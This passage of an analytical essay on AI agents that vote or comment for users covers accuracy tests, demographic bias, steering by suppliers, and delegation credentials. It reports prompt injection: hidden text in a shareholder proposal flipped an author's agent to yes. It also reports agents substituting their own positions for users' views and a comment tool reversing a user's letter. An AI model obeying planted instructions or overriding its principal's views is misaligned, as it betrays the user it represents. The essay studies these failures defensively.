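| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

A user needs 29 matches in a row to be 95% confident that the agent errs less than one time in ten. If its error rate were exactly 10%, it would answer n questions without a mistake with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 questions and 4.7% for 29. If the agent makes one mistake, she needs 46 questions in all. Ten matches out of ten, as in the Stanford class, show with the same confidence only that the error rate is below about 26%.

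Hall tested his personal delegate on a single proposal, which asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. He chose it because it was difficult. The agent recommended voting no and gave reasons he recognised as his own, which impressed him. Those reasons are some evidence that the agent knew his views, but an agent choosing at random would have matched his vote half the time.

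These calculations hold only if the test questions resemble the ones the agent will face and are fairly independent. Twenty-nine motions about executive pay are closer to one question than to 29 independent ones. A good result on them might justify letting an agent vote on executive pay, but it is very little evidence of how the agent would vote on a merger.

### Errors on the issues that matter most

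An average counts every question equally, even though some matter more to the user than others. Suppose a user tests her agent on 40 questions from her town council, and it matches 36 of her answers, or 90%. Four of the questions concern the closure of her children's school, and the agent gets three of those wrong. If she counts each school question five times, the agent's score drops to 40 out of 56, or 71%.

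An agent may well make more of its errors on the issues its user cares about most. People often hold their strongest views on subjects where they differ from others of their age, income or party, and a profile with little information about the person will mislead the agent most on those subjects. The agent also needs to know how strongly the user holds a view, which yes-or-no answers do not show. When the Stanford agents later met in a mock legislature, one abandoned its student's position on the proposal she cared about most.

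Before the test, the user should mark the questions that matter most to her, and afterwards check those answers separately. But to have the same confidence on each of three important topics, she would need at least 29 questions per topic, or 87 in total, and few people will answer that many. It is more realistic to test the agent on routine matters and have it ask her about the few issues where a mistake would make her angry.

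### How well models predict individuals

The Stanford agents used a small model and had one class session's conversation to work from. Peng and colleagues tested, on a much larger scale, whether more information helps. They built a digital twin of each person from answers to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic choices and other matters, which took people nearly two and a half hours on average. They then ran 19 new studies and compared 164 kinds of response from 1,784 people with those of their twins.

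Each of the twin's answers was scored by how close it was to the person's own. On a scale from 1 to 7, two answers can differ by at most six points, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.15 |
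| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Almost all of the gain over random answers came from the model's ability to predict how people generally respond. The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, too little to distinguish from chance. They helped more with the correlation, which measures how well the twins' answers separate high scorers from low scorers. But the correlation was still weak at 0.20, and it was even lower on political questions. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1, which the researchers had used first.

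This conflicts with more optimistic results. Park and colleagues built agents of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* cites their work as evidence that personal detail makes models more accurate and less biased. The agents matched people's answers to a standard American survey 85% as accurately as those people matched their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues object that outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions, because the data isn't public.

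Accuracy probably depends a good deal on whether the interview covered the subject being predicted. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used interview transcripts to predict how 90 people stood on two policies, a $30 minimum wage and priority for domestic job applicants, and were right 82% of the time. Their AI interviewer had asked people about these same two policies. The 82% isn't directly comparable with Peng and colleagues' figures because the measures differ. Still, models seem fairly good at reporting views a person has expressed and much worse at predicting views on something new. If so, a short interview about the motion being voted on is more useful than a long one about the user's personality.

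Models can do somewhat more than repeat party lines. In Gudiño-Rosero's study in Brazil, trained models were more accurate in 21 of 24 cases than predictions based only on people's stated political orientation. For left-wing participants' choices involving proposals by Lula, the left-wing presidential candidate, every model was at least 80% accurate, compared with 71% for orientation alone. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so party loyalty could not help predict the choice, accuracy was between 65% and 77%.

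### Whose views models predict worst

Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. Their errors also leaned in particular directions. Compared with the people they represented, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. The first two differences, which concern technology, are relevant to whether an agent is loyal to its user.

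A high average can also hide unequal treatment of whole groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how respondents to a large American survey had voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models were given each respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020 they were right about 85% of the time, but a choice between two parties is easy to guess from a person's ideology.

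The errors varied by demographic group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 underestimated the Democratic share of men's votes by 8.5 to 10.6 points in every election, and predicted a gap between men and women about three times the real one. It also underestimated the Democratic share among people with no more than a high school education, by 10.8 points in 2020. Both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by nearly 14 points, though that group had only 89 people. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so Claude's figure for all voters in 2020 was only 3.1 points off. Even so, a man who votes Democratic could have an agent that votes Republican.

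Asking Claude again did not help, because it gave the same answer, right or wrong, in all five attempts for over 99% of voters. The analysts of shareholder contests saw the opposite, possibly because their models drew on different sources each time, while Claude had only a fixed profile. Repeating a question can show whether an agent is unstable, but detecting consistent mistakes requires the user's own answers.

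An instruction to represent racial groups fairly increased Claude's error, from 12.4 to 25.8 points for Native American voters in 2020. Removing gender or education from the profile worked better. Without gender, Claude's largest error for either gender fell by 42%, and without education, its largest error for an education group fell by 64%. But removing race raised its average error across racial groups by 42%. These results don't give a general rule for which facts to leave out, but a user can run her test with and without each fact and keep the version that matches her better.

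Supporters of small parties may have a similar problem. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) used Google's Gemini to recommend parties to 6,022 respondents to a German election survey. The paper links its results to an earlier finding that models underestimate support for smaller parties. Gemini based its advice on respondents' policy preferences and priorities, so someone who votes for a small party because she trusts its local candidate would get poor advice even if the model understood her policy views perfectly.

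### When the user has no settled view

The test assumes that the user has a view for the agent to match. Hall and his co-authors found that on many issues the students did not know what they thought. Sometimes the agent suggested a principle that felt right once a student read it, and at other times it seemed to be forming the student's view for them. If a user answers the test questions twice and changes one of her answers, she probably has no settled view on that question.

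Whether the agent acts as a delegate or a trustee matters most on such questions. To compare the two approaches, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o invent biographies of 100 varied Americans, then had four models vote for each of them on two sets of policies. One set covered five subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The other covered contested issues such as immigration and the minimum wage.

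As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. In one version, the researchers combined the six scores as

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and the trustee chose the vote with the higher total. When α is 1, the distant future counts as much as the present, and when α is small it hardly counts.

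For the flood wall levy, suppose a yes vote scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70 over the six periods, because the user pays now and stays dry later, while a no vote scores 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 40. With α at 1, yes wins by 360 to 290. With α at 0.2, no wins by about 73 to 53. Whoever sets α therefore decides her vote, and she may never learn that the setting exists.

To find out what the trustees' votes were based on, the researchers also asked each model for its own position without giving it a biography. The table shows how often the votes on contested issues matched that default position when the trustees were weighted towards the long term.

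| | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Incomes over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On immigration, the delegates supported an increase for 59% of the profiles and the trustees for 92%. The models' defaults on contested issues were mostly liberal, so positions shifted most for Republican profiles.

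On issues where experts agree, the trustees generally moved closer to the expert view. Support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, partly because its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording.

The experiment cannot establish that agents should act as trustees on technical questions, although its results seem to favor this, because every model's default already matched the expert position on all five subjects. A trustee that reasoned carefully about its user's welfare would have produced the same result as one that voted its own opinion. To tell them apart, researchers would need issues on which the model's default is wrong and the experts are right. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served their interests.

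Fulay and colleagues recommend telling users when an agent acts as a trustee. A user can also check for herself by asking the agent the same question with and without her profile. If the reasons are much the same in both answers, she is probably reading the model's opinion, which she can use as advice but should not submit as her own. For questions on which she has no view, the safest instruction is for the agent to ask her or abstain.

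## Testing whether others can steer the agent

An agent can know its user's views well and still vote against them if somebody else influences what it reads or how it works. Whoever writes a proposal chooses the words the agent reads. The company that supplies the model trains it and gives it standing instructions, which the user usually can't see. Advertisers may pay that company to make the model favour them. A test with held-back questions will miss much of this influence, because nobody has a reason to tamper with the test.

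A user can look for some kinds of steering herself, but others show up only in company records or across the answers that thousands of people receive.

| Who might steer the agent | What a user can check alone | What takes an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | Whether the vote changes when she rewords the text | How often an attack works across many agents |
| Supplier of the model | Whether a rival company's model votes differently with the same profile | Hidden instructions, and errors that lean the same way for many users |
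| Advertisers | Whether the agent labels paid content | Who paid, and which users they targeted |

### Hall's attack on his own agent

Andrew Hall's personal agent recommended voting no on the Microsoft human rights proposal, which matched his own view. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall describes adding a message to the proposal, hidden from human readers, containing false claims about the proposal's backers and an instruction to vote for it. The agent switched to yes. Hall says he needed about ten minutes to work out how to do this.

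Hall thought a real shareholder might not risk hiding text in an important proposal, so he also tested whether visible changes to proposals could sway the agent he had instructed to vote like ISS. This agent was much harder to sway than the same kind of model without those instructions. But it reversed its vote on a proposal for Disney to report on its diversity efforts after he added a section claiming that major asset managers supported the idea.

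This is an informal test by one author, Hall, who picked the proposals himself and does not report how many times he repeated each attack or how often it failed. In his experience, advanced models often detect concealed text and flag it as a problem. His results are good evidence that such attacks can work, but they don't show how often they do.

An attack that rarely works is still dangerous. If a concealed message fools an agent one time in ten, a user who tests it once will probably conclude that her agent is safe. She would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. But an attacker who hides the message in a proposal that 1,000 such agents read would fool about 100 of them.

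Hall recommends instructing the agent to focus on what a proposal requires and discount claims about who supports it. This would probably have helped in both of his cases, but endorsements can also be useful. A user who knows little about pensions may sensibly follow her union's advice. She could name the organisations she trusts and have the agent look up their positions on their own websites.

### The rewording check

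Hall also wants developers to warn users when a small change in wording reverses an agent's recommendation. A user can check for this herself. She or a second model writes several versions of the proposal that would require exactly the same thing, without praise, criticism or claims about supporters. The agent votes on the original and each version in separate sessions, so that its earlier answers don't influence it. If any of the votes differ, the user decides the case herself.

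She should prepare the versions from the text a person sees on the page. Otherwise a hidden instruction could steer the second model too, and all the versions might be distorted in the same way.

Suppose a user has 40 shareholder proposals to vote on and prepares five rewordings of each, so the agent votes 240 times.

| Result of the six votes | Proposals | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| All six agree | 31 | The agent |
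| One rewording differs from the rest | 5 | The user |
| The votes split four to two or three to three | 3 | The user |
| The original differs from all five rewordings | 1 | The user, after a close look at the original |

The vote changed on nine of the 40 proposals. If she spends five minutes on each of the nine, she needs 45 minutes, compared with three hours and 20 minutes for all 40.

The proposal in the bottom row is the most suspicious. Something in the original influenced the agent and disappeared in every rewording, which is the pattern Hall's concealed message would have produced. The cause may also be innocent, such as a deadline that the rewordings left out. She could let the agent follow the majority of the six votes, which would often defeat a crude attack. But this would hide four-to-two splits from her, and such a split suggests that the agent does not know what she thinks.

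Models sometimes vote differently on identical text, so a changed vote may not be due to the rewording. To check, she can also run the original five times. If those votes vary as much as the votes on the rewordings, the agent is just inconsistent. She should decide the case herself either way, but better wording in the profile is more likely to fix an inconsistent agent than a manipulated one.

Testing with five rewordings will miss some unstable votes. If one rewording in five would change the agent's vote, the chance that none of the five changes it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten rewordings, the chance falls to about 11%, so she should use more when a lot depends on the vote.

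It can also be hard to tell which wording is neutral. Hall's agent voted no partly because it treated "human rights" as a label for a contested ideological cause. It might have voted yes on a version that asked Microsoft to report on how armies use its software. Hall would then have learned that he objected to the label more than to the report, which would be useful to know before he voted.

The check cannot detect a consistent bias. An agent that favours one party however the user phrases the question will pass every time.

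### Biases that many users share

The Dutch data protection authority found biases of this kind when it tested voting advice from chatbots. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, it compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting aids that match people's answers to the parties' positions. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to the authority's press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

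The comparison included fifteen parties, so an even spread would have put those two first about 13% of the time. But the 56% is hard to judge without knowing which views the authority entered, since a chatbot should name the PVV often if many of the test users agree with it. Stronger evidence is that the chatbots almost never named some parties, such as the centre-right CDA, even when a user's answers exactly matched that party's positions, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*.

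The authority tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral before the municipal elections of March 2026. When the chatbots named a first choice, they picked a local party 1% of the time, although local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*. The comparison is rough, because people may choose a local party for reasons that have little to do with policy. But Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* adds that the chatbots could hardly name any local parties, and a chatbot can't recommend a party it can't name. The chatbots declined only 7% of the requests for advice.

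A user could have caught this second error by asking the chatbot to list every party on her ballot and comparing its list with the official one. The same check would expose a recommendation for a party that isn't standing. The check would not have helped a CDA supporter in 2025, because a chatbot may list the CDA correctly and still never recommend it. She would have needed a conventional voting aid or a clear idea of her own views.

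The authority attributed the missing local parties to the models' training data, which probably contains little about them. It did not think anyone had biased the chatbots deliberately. If it is right, the models will make the same mistake for everyone who asks.

Errors that agents share can change the result of a vote when a larger number of independent errors would not. Suppose 10,000 people delegate their votes on a measure that 5,200 of them support. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of voting the wrong way, about 520 supporters' agents vote no and 480 opponents' agents vote yes. The errors nearly cancel out, and the measure still passes with 51.6%. If instead all the agents run on one model with a slight bias against the measure, 520 supporters' agents might vote no while every opponent's agent votes correctly. The measure would then fail with 46.8%, even though the agents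 made only about half as many errors.

No user could see this from her own results, because her agent is right at least nine times out of ten. Only someone who compares many users' votes with their views can see which way the errors go. A biased model would also distort young people's votes the most. In a Dutch survey reported by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

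Agents are also easier to manipulate when many of them run on the same model. Hall imagines three systems controlling 80% of shareholder votes. A company or activist would then only have to find out which phrases sway those three. Human advisers already create a similar problem. ISS and Glass Lewis hold over 90% of their market, and Hall cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might shift the result by 20 percentage points. But someone writing a proposal can't privately test a hundred drafts on ISS's staff, as they could on a model.

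### Steering by the supplier and its advertisers

A supplier can also steer its model on purpose. An opinion piece in The New Republic lists several cases involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In one, somebody edited Grok's standing instructions to stop it naming Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. In July 2025, journalists found that the newly launched Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. They saw the searches in the model's reasoning log, so an attentive user might have noticed them too. Standing instructions are harder to check because users seldom see them.

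A model's political bias doesn't prove that its supplier steered it. In a Stanford and Dartmouth study, over 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' answers to political questions and perceived nearly every major model as leaning left. The New Republic attributes this lean mainly to the models' training text. The cause matters little to a user whose agent votes wrongly, but it determines whether the supplier has deceived her.

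A user can test an agent's loyalty with matched pairs of questions. If her agent runs on Google's Gemini, she might ask how it would vote on a proposal that Google's parent company report its energy use, then ask about the same proposal at a company with no stake in the model. Suppose she tries ten pairs, and the agent votes the same way in six and favors Google's parent in the other four. If the agent were equally likely to favor either company whenever its votes differed, all four differences would still go in the same direction one time in eight. Her result would therefore be only a reason for suspicion. An auditor could get clearer evidence by running a thousand pairs.

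Advertisers are harder for a user to detect. Erikson reports that OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and warns that chatbots could suggest sponsored political content or let campaigns tailor their messages to narrow groups of voters. A user might notice a label on her own screen but can't see what the chatbot tells other users. Erikson wants chatbots to show users when and how a political advertisement targets them. The European Union already requires this of online platforms, and the major ones responded by refusing all political advertising.

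Such labels would be less useful for AI representatives. A label helps a person discount what she reads, but she won't see it if her agent votes while she is asleep. An advertiser could also influence the agent without persuading her. A ban on paid influence over agents that submit comments or vote would therefore work better than labels.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to make suppliers publish their standing instructions. This would expose edits like the one made to Grok, especially if suppliers also had to publish each change with its date. It would not reveal a bias that came from training, and people who read the instructions may still be unable to predict the votes. The agent that Hall told to vote like ISS changed some of its votes when his instructions stressed, for example, "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". When the Dutch government discussed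 a voting aid built on Claude, it said that such models remain unreliable even under very strict instructions (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Publishing the instructions would also help people write proposals that exploit them. Suppliers could instead show auditors the full text and give users a summary, but users would then have to trust the auditors.

Hall would prefer suppliers to offer models with a range of political outlooks rather than one supposedly neutral model for everybody. Errors would then be less uniform, and a user could run two models and decide for herself when they disagreed. But models from different companies may share the same weaknesses. The Dutch authority found local parties missing from five chatbots, each made by a different company, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems.

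Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue for agents that users control instead of agents that serve the platforms. A user who runs her own agent can read its instructions, replace the model and keep advertisers out, but she also becomes responsible for its security. Control over an agent gives her some protection against its supplier, but very little against the people who write the texts it reads. Hall wrote his agent's instructions himself, and the altered proposal still misled it.

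The law could also impose a duty of loyalty on suppliers, like the one that lawyers owe their clients. It would forbid a supplier to put its own or an advertiser's interests ahead of the user's, even if it disclosed the conflict in its terms of service. A supplier could defend a biased vote by claiming that the agent had acted as a trustee, though courts could limit this defence by holding the supplier to the written mandate. The user would still have to prove disloyalty, which would be difficult because an outsider can't tell from a biased vote whether the cause was disloyalty or poor training data.

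Independent audits would help with that problem, and Erikson proposes them for voting advice. Suppliers would have to adopt internal policies on elections, and auditors would examine both the policies and the advice. Erikson adds that no remedy should prescribe a "right" way to vote. This restriction makes general chatbots difficult to audit, but it is less of a problem for representatives, because auditors can compare an agent's votes with what its user wanted. An audit can also go out of date within a week if the supplier changes the model.

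### The US proposal on undisclosed objectives

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed to treat some steering as deception. Under its draft policy statement, companies that distort their systems' output for undisclosed ideological purposes could be breaking the existing ban on deceptive business practices (FTC, 2026). The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the draft for comment.

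As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains the reasoning, AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask. Consumers therefore expect truthful and accurate output, and a company may deceive them by steering the output towards aims they did not request and would not reasonably expect. In a summary of its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC adds that a company may avoid the charge by truthfully disclosing its model's aims and making clear that it puts other aims ahead of its users' aims.

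Critics dispute almost every step. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the agency must find out, not assume, what a company led consumers to believe. When a claim is only implied and its meaning isn't evident, the agency needs outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understood it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that every model reflects its designers' choices, so there is no "unaltered" version to measure distortion against. It also considers those choices to be protected speech and the disclaimers to be compelled speech.

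These two objections are weaker for an AI representative than for a general chatbot. A company that sells an agent to vote as its user would vote has made an explicit promise, so the agency would have less to infer. The agent would be judged against the user's own instructions, so nobody would have to define an unbiased model. The constitutional objection would probably be weaker too, because the agent is supposed to express the user's opinions, not its supplier's.

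Other critics distrust the proposal's purpose. In its announcement, the agency singles out Colorado's AI law, accusing it of pushing companies to alter their models for ideological reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the draft treats efforts to correct discrimination as bias. The New Republic asks who will decide what counts as ideological, and notes that the draft mentions xAI only once, in a footnote on how companies advertise accuracy. A rule against secret steering would do little for users if officials enforced it only against companies whose politics they disliked.

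On 25 September the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also suggested that developers who instruct AI agents should be liable for the harm those agents do, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*. His remark followed several incidents in which agents had gained unauthorised access to data. It is less clear how this would apply to a representative, which follows instructions from its supplier, its user and sometimes a stranger who has tampered with a proposal.

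Comments on the FTC's draft policy closed on 31 July. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reports that the agency had not finalised the policy or said when it might, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. It adds that the agency has no test to tell deliberate steering from an honest mistake. To prove intent, investigators would probably need a supplier's instructions, training records and internal messages, which users never see.

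## Proving that the user authorised the agent

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules on gas heaters. The rules would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage people to switch to electric ones. Most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments, but the district had received more than 20,000 emails against these rules. The emails came through CiviClick, which sells campaign software that it advertises as AI-powered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

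Some of the emails looked odd. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, although any platform that sends mail for its users might produce the same pattern. Staff asked 172 of the named senders whether they knew about the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it.

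### What five replies can show

If the five people who answered were a random sample of all the named senders, the share who would deny knowledge of their comments could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Even that range is too narrow, because it ignores the 167 people who did not answer. The number of false comments could be as low as three of the 172 (under 2%) if all of those people sent theirs, or as high as 170 (almost 99%) if none did.

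Missing replies could bias the result in either direction. People who learn that a stranger has written in their name have a good reason to reply, which would make false comments look more common than they are. But nobody replies from an invented address, which would hide some of the worst cases. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district had already examined the emails' language and metadata. If staff then chose the 172 senders because their emails looked the most suspicious, those senders do not represent the rest.

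The replies are reasonable evidence that some comments lacked their senders' permission, but they do not support the phrase "flood of fake comments", which appears in the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). The district itself said too few people had answered for it to draw a conclusion.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that AI wrote the letters and suggests that the three people may have forgotten sending them. That is possible, since filling in an online form takes seconds. He had earlier said that the campaign contacted over half a million people. If so, about one in 25 responded, and a genuine campaign might well get that response rate. But he declined to explain how the company found people or produced the messages, citing confidentiality agreements. With the company's records, the district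 could probably answer most of the questions that its survey left open.

It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced it. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had made the "ultimate difference", but he has an interest in saying so because he sells such campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* describes other pressures despite its title. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and a court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the board meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances.

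Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to a Sierra Club press release in CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Nobody had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote, around March 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (late August 2026) does not mention one.

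A similar dispute arose further north, where the Bay Area's air district was considering its own rule on gas water heaters. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company sent the district at least 85 letters for a business group, the Bay Area Council. Ten of the people named on the letters told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written them. The council denied using AI.

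### Four questions about a comment

People on both sides of these disputes argue over whether the comments are "fake", but a comment can be fake in several ways. A receiving body may need to ask four questions, which I will call personhood, identity, authority and approval.

| | Question | A comment that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood | Is there a real person behind it? | A program invents a resident |
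| Identity | Is it the person named? | A neighbour signs with her name |
| Authority | Did she authorise this agent or platform to act for her? | A campaign takes her name from a mailing list |
| Approval | Did she approve this text? | Her agent sends something she has not read |

The three people who denied knowledge of their CiviClick comments evidently exist. If they remember correctly, the comments failed on authority.

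A campaign in August 2026 shows how a comment can fail solely because the person did not approve its text. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities invited Californians to write to the state's attorney general about his lawsuit against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. An archival producer typed a message thanking him for working to block the merger. As she recounts in The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, the site's AI tool produced a letter with her name and ZIP code that urged him to drop his opposition. The tool also added a memory of struggling to find work.

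The group's spokesman later told her that this should not have happened, but he also complained that she had knowingly entered a contrary answer to test the system. The tool had at least put the draft in her own email account, where she could delete it. The Contrarian's *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* quotes a resident who said that the group's earlier campaign in Knoxville sent messages straight to county commissioners when people's answers supported the group's position.

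Whether AI wrote a comment is separate from all four questions. Someone can forge letters without AI, and a resident who has a chatbot improve her own letter misleads nobody. California's new law on AI in public comment mixes the two issues. It forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person engaged with an agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). If CiviClick used no AI in the Southern California campaign, that ban would not have covered its emails even if somebody had forged every one, although other laws against fraud might have. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies.

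The law, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, also excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may take part in public meetings, comment on rules or request records. It still allows people to use AI agents for their own dealings with an agency, if they do so about as often as an ordinary person would. An AI representative therefore seems to count as the user's tool, and its comments seem to count as the user's own. But the limit on volume is vague. A baker whose agent comments on sixty proposals a year may exceed it even if she has authorised and read every comment.

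### How a delegation credential works

Agencies still need a way to check whether the user authorised the agent. A delegation credential is a digitally signed statement that a particular agent may do particular things for a particular person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building one by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. An identity provider, such as a government login service, vouches for the user, a second record describes the agent, and a delegation record connects the two and limits what the agent may do.

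The signatures depend on pairs of keys, which are very long numbers. The owner of a pair signs with the private key, which she keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

Suppose a baker wants her agent to comment on a regional air district's proposed rule about gas ovens. She signs in through her identity provider and uses an app to limit the agent to that rule's docket (the district's file on the rule) for thirty days. The app then signs the credential with her private key.

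| Part of the credential | The baker's choice |
|---|---|
| User | Her name, confirmed by the identity provider |
| Agent | The public key of her agent |
| Receiving body | The regional air district |
| Permitted act | Submit one written comment |
| Docket | 27-114, gas ovens |
| Valid | 1 to 30 March 2027 |
| Revocation | Entry 5021 on a public status list |

When the agent submits its comment, it presents the credential. The district replies with a random number it has never used before, and the agent signs this number together with the comment. A thief who copied the credential could not produce this signature without the agent's private key.

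The district's software then checks both signatures and whether it trusts the identity provider. It compares the credential with the request to confirm that the district and docket match, the date is in March and no earlier comment was made under the same credential. Finally, it looks up entry 5021 to see whether the baker has revoked the credential.

If she revokes the credential on 10 March, the district should refuse a comment that arrives on 11 March. However, a district that downloads the status list once a day could accept comments for up to 24 hours after she revokes the credential. A comment that the agent submitted on 9 March stays on file unless she withdraws it separately. The expiry date protects her if she forgets about the agent, since the credential is invalid from 31 March.

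These limits can stop some attacks. If prompt injection leads the agent to comment on water heaters, the district will refuse the comment because the docket is wrong. But if it leads the agent to praise the oven rule, which the baker opposes, the comment will pass every check. Software can easily compare a docket number or a date, but it cannot reliably tell whether a page of text respects an instruction like "oppose this unless small bakeries are exempt". South and colleagues suggest translating such instructions into structured permissions that software can enforce. The baker would then have to check the translation, which would probably lose some of what she means.

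To show that she also approved the comment, the baker can read the final text and have her app sign a fingerprint of it, which is a short code computed from the text. Changing even a comma produces a different code. The district recomputes the code from the comment it receives and compares the two. This adds little work for a comment on a regulation, which she should read before it goes out anyway, but would be much less practical for votes at forty companies.

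A valid signature also does not prove that the user understood what she signed. Many people click through permission screens without reading them. A campaign could put a two-year mandate covering every environmental rule in California behind a button marked "Add my name", and the resulting credential would still be valid. The receiving body can reduce this risk by accepting only narrow credentials, such as ones for a single docket.

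### Agent identifiers and standards

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session, identifiers linked to information that other people may need. An organisation dealing with an agent could use its identifier to find out who operates the agent and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

Identifiers could also show that agents from one operator wrote 4,000 of the 5,000 comments on a docket. The district would then know that a single biased model could have shaped most of the comments, though this would not make them invalid. However, an identifier does not show that the user gave permission, and a dishonest operator will not register its agents unless receiving bodies refuse agents without identifiers.

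Standards bodies are working on the underlying technology. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It concentrates on agents that organisations use internally. A bank can set the rules for both its own agent and the database the agent reads, but no single organisation runs both the baker's agent and the air district.

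The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that current standards work fairly well within one organisation but leave gaps where agents cross between organisations or pass tasks to other agents. It also wants agents to act openly on a user's behalf instead of impersonating her. An agent that logs in with the user's password is impersonating her, because the website cannot tell them apart. She also cannot cut off the agent without changing her password.

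### One person, one voice, without a name

A delegation credential that names the user sometimes gives a receiving body more information than it needs. If a council only wants to know that 300 different people object to a bus lane, it does not need their names. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose having an issuer check that each applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential, perhaps by examining a passport or meeting the applicant in person. The holder can then prove to a website that she has a credential without revealing which one.

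The proposal requires the issuer to give each person at most one credential, and says that nobody, including the issuer, should be able to connect what that person does on different websites. These requirements appear to conflict, since a council that cannot identify a commenter might be unable to tell that she has commented twice.

One way to reconcile them is to give her a different pseudonym for each docket. Her credential contains a secret number s, and her app computes a tag

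t = H(s, d)

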